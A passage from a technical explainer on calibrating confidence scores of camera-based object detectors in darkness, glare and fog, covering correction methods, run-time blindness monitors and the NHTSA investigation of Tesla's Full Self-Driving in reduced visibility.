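Here q is the share of labelled images whose score is no higher than the current prediction's, and a and b are positive numbers fitted on clean images. If a is 2 and b is 1, a prediction with q = 0.9 gets T = 1.2, and one with q = 0.1 gets T = 2.8. As with ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy doesn't change.

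The study fitted the method on clean photographs from CIFAR-100 and tested it on artificially damaged ones. These are the ECEs, in percent, for a vision transformer at each level of damage. HFE is an older method that needs sample images from the new conditions.

| Strength | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | HFE | Quantile scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 13.78 | 5.44 | 3.35 |
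| 2 | 19.00 | 16.79 | 14.40 | 7.34 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 15.63 | 9.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 26.69 | 23.64 | 17.54 | 12.12 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 20.55 | 15.62 | 9.89 |

These are large gains for a method with two fitted numbers. The paper attributes them to the use of ranks, on the grounds that ranks should change less than raw scores when images get worse. But the more important reason is probably that the software looks up each rank in the clean set, so if damage lowers all the scores, every rank falls and every temperature rises.

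Quantile scaling can help in bad light only if the light lowers the scores. A box that scores 0.95 has the same rank by day and at night, so it gets nearly the same correction. Bad light often lowers the scores of ordinary classifiers, but thick fog didn't lower those of the confident vision-language models tested in it.

Making the method more flexible by using ten line segments instead of one made it less robust. Its error on clean images was almost the same, but its error at the highest strength rose from 9.89% to 10.64%. The study used tiny photographs with one class per image and didn't test object detectors or real night images.

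### Isotonic regression for detectors

Isotonic regression assumes only that boxes with higher scores should be correct at least as often as boxes with lower scores. Engineers sort labelled boxes by score and merge neighbouring groups wherever the share correct falls as the score rises. Suppose four groups of 100 boxes each have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and are 10%, 35%, 25% and 70% correct. The middle two are out of order, so they merge into one group that is 30% correct. The new scores are 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70.

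A step function can correct both overconfidence at high scores and underconfidence at low ones, which a single temperature can't, but it needs much more data. For one of Beemelmanns and colleagues' detectors, the class-by-class version had 1,364 fitted parameters, compared with ten for temperature scaling. A step function also erases differences within a step, so boxes that scored 0.4 and 0.6 become tied if both scores fall in the same step.

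Corrections have worked better in recent studies than in early tests on damaged photographs. Tomani and colleagues found that isotonic regression fitted on clean images raised the error of six of their seven ImageNet networks. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it to a detector using clear street images, and it lowered the calibration error (LaECE₀) in simulated fog from 18.5% to 10.0%. Beemelmanns and colleagues' results with PETR also suggest an improvement.

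One possible reason is that a detector is more overconfident about some classes than others, and a separate correction for each class still helps in bad light. PETR's D-ECE under damage was 12.0% with one step function fitted to all classes and 7.4% with one fitted to each class. However, D-ECE averages over classes, which favours fitting each class separately.

Calibration also depends on the choice of detector. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that small single-pass detectors kept more consistent calibration in unfamiliar weather than two-stage and transformer-based ones, and that scores became less reliable as visibility fell. Transformers did well in earlier tests of image classifiers, but that advantage may not carry over to detection.

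### Separate settings for each condition

The most direct solution to the opening example is to switch between two temperatures, 1 for day and 3.5 for night. This needs labelled images from each condition and a reliable way to tell which one the car is in. A clock or light sensor can identify night, but not a wet road full of reflections or a police car just ahead.

Taylor and colleagues used separate detection thresholds on real images, without correcting the scores. At night, these kept YOLOv8's misses to 20% but produced at least 43 false alarms per image. On DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, there were only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing the weather, and the group's attempts to recognise fog from the camera image failed.

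Keeping misses under a fixed limit can add many false alarms in the dark. If a night image has ten objects, lowering the threshold enough to cut the misses from three to two may add dozens of false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues instead counted each miss as λ false alarms, separate thresholds for each kind of weather had 0.98 to 1.03 times the weighted error total of a single threshold, so they brought almost no benefit. This would be expected if boxes near the threshold were about equally likely to be real in all conditions, because the best threshold is the score at which a box has a 1/(1 + λ) chance of being real.

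The group therefore proposes estimating the probability for each box. A set of decision trees takes 68 inputs, including the score, the box's size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes and the detector's internal outputs. It doesn't require weather information. The trees were trained on about 22,000 labelled driving images, and their ECE on other images from the same collection was 0.11 percentage points.

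That figure is less impressive than it looks because the detector returned about 150 boxes per training image. Most were probably background, which is easy to score near zero and so lowers the average error. On the foggy photographs in DAWN, boxes with an estimated probability of 9% were real 17% of the time, so the trees were underconfident in fog at the cut-off for λ = 10. Taylor and colleagues plan to test a separate correction for each condition, and their full evaluation is still to come.

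### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the scores of several networks that learned the same task from different random starting settings. On a clear image, five networks might all score "car" at about 0.95. On a dark image they might give 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.40, which average 0.70. The disagreement lowers the score without any information about the light. Averaging doesn't help if all the networks rely on the same misleading cue, such as a pair of lamps, because they then give the same wrong answer.

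Averaging the outputs of several networks worked well for the classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues tested in 2019. Object detectors' outputs are harder to average because each network returns its own list of boxes, and software must match the boxes that mark the same object.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six PETR detectors on ordinary driving images, and it did worse than a single uncorrected detector. D-ECE rose from 8.6% to 9.1%, and average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. The researchers blame the merging step, which often grouped neighbouring traffic cones or barriers into one object. This step also discarded any box that only one detector had found, which could remove a dark car that the other five had missed. Twelve detectors did no better than six. The study doesn't report how the ensemble performed on damaged images.

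Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, note that ensembles need extra training and memory. Ensembles can also be too slow for live video. If one detector takes 20 ms per frame, six running in turn on the same card take 120 ms, but a camera at 30 frames a second allows only 33 ms for each frame.

### Adding calibration to the training

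Training can also discourage misleading scores directly. Krishnan and Tickoo divide each batch of training images into four groups, according to whether the network's answer is right and whether its uncertainty is below a threshold. They then measure

AvU = (right and certain + wrong and uncertain) / all predictions

If 70 of 100 predictions are right and certain, 10 are right but uncertain, 15 are wrong but certain and 5 are wrong and uncertain, AvU is (70 + 5)/100 = 0.75. Training adds a smooth version of −log AvU (about 0.29 here) to the usual loss, so the network can lower its loss by becoming less certain about its wrong answers. Krishnan and Tickoo report better calibration than existing methods on artificially damaged photographs.

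The extra loss mainly rewards discrimination. A network that gave every right answer a score of 0.8 and every wrong one 0.4 could reach a perfect AvU of 1 and still be poorly calibrated. The network also learns from this loss only about the mistakes it makes in training. As Krishnan and Tickoo say of training on damaged images, it is hard in practice to cover everything a system will meet in use.

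Cal-DETR, a 2023 method for detectors, compares the outputs of successive network layers and lowers the score when they disagree. It also blends the outputs for different objects during training to discourage extreme scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted it for 3D detection. Their version raised PETR's D-ECE on ordinary images from 8.6% to 9.3% and left a lidar-based detector's D-ECE almost unchanged, at about 15.5%. They note that Cal-DETR was designed for 2D images with more evenly balanced classes, and they give no results for it on damaged images. Class-by-class isotonic regression, which requires no retraining, lowered the same detectors' D-ECE to 3.0% and 1.9%.

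### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of answers contains the right one, without changing the scores. To get a 90% guarantee for a classifier, engineers take 99 labelled images, compute 1 minus the score of the correct class for each, and find the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.90, the software returns every class with a score of at least 0.10. An image with scores of 0.84 for "car", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "background" then gets the answer "car or truck". Across many repetitions, such sets contain the right class at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is.

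The guarantee requires the labelled and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Labelled daytime images and new night images aren't exchangeable. Even when the labelled images include both day and night, the guarantee covers only the average. If 90% of the images are from daytime and the sets contain the correct answer 92% of the time by day, they can contain it only 72% of the time at night and still average 90%. When a network is confidently wrong in the dark, it returns a set containing a single wrong answer.

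For detectors, the same reasoning can limit missed objects. Let R(τ) be the average share of objects missed at threshold τ in n labelled images, and let α be the largest acceptable share. Conformal risk control chooses the highest τ for which

[n × R(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

With α = 20% and 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in the labelled images. With 20 images, the limit falls to 16%, because a smaller sample needs a wider margin.

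On DAWN, Taylor and colleagues kept the misses on new images between 18.8% and 19.4% by setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the limit on misses in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate calibration extends the guarantee on misses to each condition, provided that the new images are exchangeable with the labelled ones from that condition. However, if most night images are easy, a detector can meet a 20% limit at night and still lose a police car with flashing lights for seven of every 18 frames.

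Weighting can restore the guarantee when conditions change. The sets again contain the right answer as often as promised if the weights equal the true ratio w(x) from the section on reweighting and the right answer for a given image hasn't changed. In practice the ratio has to be estimated, and the estimate fails when labelled and new images barely overlap, as it does for CPCS and TransCal. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2024 variant that gives less weight to labelled examples thought to differ most from the new ones. In simulated data with sudden changes, it lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. Its formal guarantee includes a penalty for the remaining difference between old and new data, which is unknown, so the weights have to be guessed.

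Some conformal methods for detectors don't account for missed objects. One that Taylor and colleagues review guarantees the position of a box only for objects the detector has found. Another, for railway signals, enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the signals, but it couldn't meet its target with two of three detectors because an image with no boxes has nothing to enlarge. Calibrating the threshold accounts for missed objects, but it can't guarantee a miss rate below the share of objects that the detector doesn't find at any threshold. For YOLOv8, that rules out a 5% limit on misses.

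### What each correction needs and gains

Of the corrections in this table, only separate thresholds have been tested on real night roads. The results come from different images and measures, so their sizes can't be compared between rows. ECE and D-ECE are percentages, and lower is better.

| Correction | Labelled images needed | Extra computation | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on noisy copies | Clean images | None in use | Synthetic damage | ECE 10.6 → 7.4, compared with a clean fit |
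| Surrogate adaptive calibration | Clean images, plus about 100 unlabelled new ones | Comparing average scores | Synthetic damage without lighting changes, drawings | ECE 16.1 → 10.7 on drawings |
| Reweighting (TransCal) | Clean images, plus many unlabelled new ones | A new classifier for each condition | Same as above, plus household objects | ECE 13.9 → 11.3 on household objects, 16.1 → 52.2 on drawings |
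| Density added to isotonic regression | Ordinary driving images | 0.6–9 ms per batch | Synthetic darkness and brightness | D-ECE 8.4 → 6.5 in darkness, 9.1 → 8.7 in brightness |
| Quantile scaling | Clean images | Almost none | Synthetic damage | ECE 29.3 → 9.9 at the highest strength, compared with temperature scaling |
| Isotonic regression for each class | Ordinary driving images, enough for every class | Almost none | Synthetic darkness, brightness and weather | D-ECE 13.0 → 7.4 |
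| Separate thresholds | Images from every condition | Recognising the condition | Real night and bad weather | Misses 28–36% → 20% at night, with 43–117 false alarms per image |
| Ensemble of six detectors | Training images only | Six times the training and running time | Ordinary driving images | D-ECE 8.6 → 9.1 |
| Cal-DETR | Training images only | Retraining | Ordinary driving images | D-ECE 8.6 → 9.3 |
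| Weighted conformal risk control | Images that overlap with the new conditions | Estimating the weights | Simulated data | Misses 24.6% → 19.6%, target 20% |

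## Detecting that the camera cannot see

Most of these corrections adjust a score that the detector has already given, so they can't help when glare hides a car and the detector returns no box for it. A high score doesn't prove that the view is clear, since the confident vision-language models reported almost as much confidence in thick fog as on a plain grey image. A car therefore needs a run-time monitor, a separate check that estimates during the drive whether the camera can still see the road.

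### Checks on the image

The simplest monitor counts the pixels that are saturated or completely black and raises an alarm when they exceed, say, 5% of the frame. A low sun that saturates 12% of the frame would trigger the alarm, but the monitor would miss a headlamp that saturates only the area around a distant car, because a car 30 m away filled just 0.9% of the frame in the emergency-light tests. To catch such local saturation, engineers can divide the frame into 144 tiles and check those that cover the lane ahead. A single saturated tile is then easy to notice, although it makes up only 0.7% of the image.

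Flare can hide a car without saturating any pixels. In the earlier night example, flare cut the car's contrast to 3.3% but left the pixels less than 3% full, so a count of saturated pixels would not detect the problem. A count of black pixels can miss a dark scene when amplified noise lifts its pixels above black. Both counts can also raise false alarms, because snow or a white lorry can saturate part of the image, and the sky above an unlit road is black every night.

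An image-quality model is a network that estimates how blurred, noisy or hazy an image is, so it could detect the haze caused by flare. Engineers can train it on clean images with artificial damage, but it may then fail to detect kinds of damage that they didn't simulate. A good quality score also doesn't guarantee that objects are visible. If the camera's processor smooths the noise out of a dark area, the result can look clean even though a car has disappeared from it. Conversely, a grainy image may still show a car clearly.

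A more direct approach is to train the monitor to predict the detector's misses. Engineers run the detector on labelled drives, mark the frames in which it missed an object, and use those marks as training labels. This needs labelled misses from every kind of bad light, including scenes in which people can't see the object in the camera image either. Lidar can supply the labels for those scenes. Even a coarser task can be difficult. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise fog from the camera image and failed.

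### Unfamiliar features and disagreeing models

A monitor can also measure how far an image's features lie from those of known images, and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a limit. If engineers set the limit so that 1% of ordinary frames exceed it, about 1% of frames on similar drives will cause a false alarm. Such a monitor should detect overexposure, because PETR's internal features moved steadily further from those of known images as brightness increased. But if a network was trained on thousands of dark roads, the features of a nearly black frame may lie close to those of known images, whether or not there is a car in the dark. The monitor could also raise an alarm for an odd-looking lorry in full daylight.

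Another option is to run several detectors and measure how much their scores differ. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this with five detectors at NIST, the US standards institute, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h. The researchers tested 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects partly hiding the sign. They set any score below 0.20 to zero, then took the mean and standard deviation of the five scores.

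These invented scores for a stop sign show what the standard deviation can miss:

| Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement among the detectors reveals the partial failure in the second row. In the third row every detector misses the sign, so they agree completely and the mean falls to zero, just as they would on a road with no sign. Only someone who already knows the sign is there could tell from these values that the detectors had failed. All five were trained on COCO, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

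Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low light harmed detection most. In their breakdown by fog and sun height for YOLOv8, scores varied most in dense fog and darkness, with the sun 10° below the horizon. The simulation also varied the sun's horizontal position, which changes the glare, but glare was not among the strongest effects they reported. A few drives with a real camera confirmed that detection got worse in bad conditions.

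Their test of safe behaviour is useful beyond stop signs. The mean score had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above 0.75. A score that swings with an emergency light would fail this test even if its average were high, and each dip could make the car release its brakes.

### Radar and lidar

Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves and laser light, so glare and darkness affect them much less than a camera. If radar reports an object in the lane 80 m ahead for half a second and the camera reports nothing, one of the two is wrong. This comparison can catch a single missed car in an image that no other monitor flags.

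Comparing the camera with radar fails when both sensors miss the same object. Radar software often discounts stationary objects because bridges and roadside signs also return echoes, so it can miss a parked police car. On an empty road neither sensor reports anything, so a blind camera goes unnoticed until an object appears. Lidar is better here because it also measures the road surface, which software can continuously compare with the lane edges the camera finds. However, droplets in heavy rain can interfere with lidar's light.

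When the sensors disagree, the car needs a rule for which to trust. Suppose that at night the camera misses 30% of cars and radar misses 10%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses 3%, while one that brakes only when both do misses 37%. But braking on either report causes more false alarms. If the camera produces one per 1,000 km and radar two, braking on either gives about three, and requiring both gives almost none.

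Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar on similar grounds. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as writing that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. A poor radar can add false alarms if it can trigger braking. Without that power, it could still serve as a monitor, slowing the car or warning the driver when it repeatedly contradicts the camera.

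The complaints about false braking don't clearly support him. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints of unexpected slowing rose after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. The increase also followed a recall for false braking that year, so publicity may explain part of it.

### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the camera is rarely blind. Suppose 1% of driving minutes are degraded, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of clear ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it raises 95 true alarms in the 100 degraded minutes and 198 false alarms in the 9,900 clear minutes. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, or 32%, are true.

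| Share of minutes degraded | True alarms in 10,000 minutes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The same monitor is therefore far more useful on a road that runs into a low sun than on an overcast afternoon, and software could use the time, the map and the weather report to adjust how much weight it gives an alarm. For 90% of alarms in the middle row to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original. Engineers can usually achieve this by raising the alarm limit, but the monitor then catches fewer of the degraded minutes.

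The 2% false-alarm rate is per minute. At 30 frames a second, a monitor with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each frame would raise one in practically every minute. Designers can avoid this by making the monitor wait for a run of bad frames, but a flashing light may never produce a long enough run. If the light spoils 0.3 seconds of each 0.77-second cycle, a monitor that waits for half a second of consecutive bad frames never raises an alarm. A monitor that counts bad frames over two seconds would detect the problem, but its alarm would come later.

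### Time for a driver to take over

A warning is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. Vassilev and colleagues calculate stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. They use 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet. They cite reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers, and up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. At 100 km/h, the formula gives these distances:

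| Reaction time | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 81 m | 188 m |
| 2 seconds | 109 m | 216 m |
| 8 seconds | 276 m | 382 m |

Each half-second the monitor takes to raise the alarm adds another 14 m to the stopping distance. If fog limits the view to 60 m, no driver in the table can stop in time, even on a dry road. The car would have to warn the driver before entering the fog, or already be going more slowly.

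Glare is different because a driver may still see what the camera can't. But a late warning leaves the driver less time to look up, understand the scene and brake. In the crashes with video that led to the earlier Autopilot investigation, the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds. A slow takeover could use up all of that time.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

The main public case of a camera system that may have failed to detect that it could not see is the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. On 17 October 2024, the regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian,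 and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek describes as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and lists six more recent incidents for study.

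The allegation has also become more specific since 2024, when it concerned a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. NHTSA now says that Tesla's degradation detection system may fail to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla developed that system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA has not found a defect, but it reported that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Missed objects and missing warnings therefore occurred together, as they would if the same unreadable image caused both the detector and its monitor to fail. NHTSA's summaries don't establish that this was the cause.

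The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has a separate inquiry into late reports, and its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. The fatal crash in the visibility case took place on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024.

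### Tesla's updates and its position

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. It apparently made no such claim about the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

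NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture.

Raw sensor values would preserve detail that image processing discards, but they would not recover detail where glare had saturated the pixels. Avoiding saturation would require a shorter exposure, which would capture less light from the dark parts of the scene. The claim that glare no longer degrades the cameras at all therefore needs test results to support it, and Tesla does not appear to have published any.

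Tesla makes much bolder claims about bad conditions in its public statements than in its manuals. In its 2026 request for information, NHTSA lists a post by the company that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each of 15 such examples implies more capability than the system has. It also notes that Tesla's manuals and its earlier messages to the agency require an attentive driver at all times.

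### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, many of which concern the quantities a monitor depends on. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It also asks how the system identifies an obscured view, giving "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as examples, and which conditions the system can't recognise.

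NHTSA asks for information about two parts of the system, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants their cut-off points, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of true and false alarms. With those counts, the agency could repeat the alarm calculation above for Tesla's own monitor. It also asks which changes since April 2023 were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

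Tesla must also describe how photon counting works, say which cars and software versions have it, and supply its tests in reduced visibility. For each crash, it must assess whether photon counting would have improved detection and the car's response.

The request that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and asks for related messages, reports and test records. Electrek says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title, because the contents aren't public.

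NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and driver alerts. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have published neither Tesla's answers nor a decision to close the case or seek a recall, though Tesla may well have answered privately. Land Line's article on the March upgrade, *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

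The public record doesn't show whether the system's confidence scores were miscalibrated. A monitor could have given too high a probability that the view was clear. It could also have had calibrated scores but a badly chosen cut-off, or have detected the problem in time but alerted the driver too late. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need the monitor's scores from many drives, with and without degraded visibility, and a record of what the cameras could see.

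### Slowing, warning, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is the least disruptive response to a false alarm. A car that drops from 100 to 80 km/h for one minute loses about 12 seconds. With 198 false alarms in 10,000 minutes, the total loss is about 40 minutes, or 0.4% of the driving time. But slowing suddenly is dangerous when another car is close behind. In the incidents covered by NHTSA's inquiry into unexpected braking, Teslas traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph with nothing in front of them. NHTSA closed the inquiry in 2026, citing Tesla's updates, fewer incidents and the low hazard to the people in the cars.

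How much a car should slow down depends on who will brake. On a dry road with 60 m of visibility, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of 83 km/h for a reaction time of 1 second, 66 km/h for 2 seconds and only 25 km/h for 8 seconds, so a car that relies on an unprepared driver has to slow down much more than one that can brake for itself.

A false warning doesn't slow the car, but it reduces the driver's trust in later warnings. If two alarms in three are false, many drivers will learn to ignore them. A quieter warning annoys people less but is easier to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. It isn't yet publicly known whether false alarms contributed to the change.

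Handing over control is riskier, because a false alarm can turn off a working system and give the car to someone who isn't ready. In a 2025 message to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a function that seemed to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who may be unable to supervise it continuously. Drowsy drivers are also poorly prepared to take over at short notice. The car can reduce this risk by continuing to steer while it slows, until the driver has clearly taken control.

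Stopping protects the people in the car only if the traffic behind can stop too. A car that halts in its lane in fog or glare becomes the kind of stationary obstacle that other cars' cameras miss, and it can pull onto the shoulder only if it can detect the shoulder. False alarms occur about once every 50 minutes of clear driving, and stopping after each one would be unacceptable.

The threshold rule for detections also works for choosing a response. If failing to act when the camera is blind is λ times as bad as acting needlessly, the car should act when the probability of blindness is at least 1/(1 + λ). For slowing down, λ might be 50, which gives a threshold of about 2%. For stopping in a lane, λ might be 1, which gives 50%. An alarm that is true 32% of the time would then justify slowing but not stopping.

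A second monitor can justify the stronger response. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will raise an alarm in 90% of degraded minutes and 0.04% of clear ones, and 96% of these joint alarms will be correct. Two checks on the same camera image would rarely be that independent, so the second monitor should preferably use radar or lidar instead.
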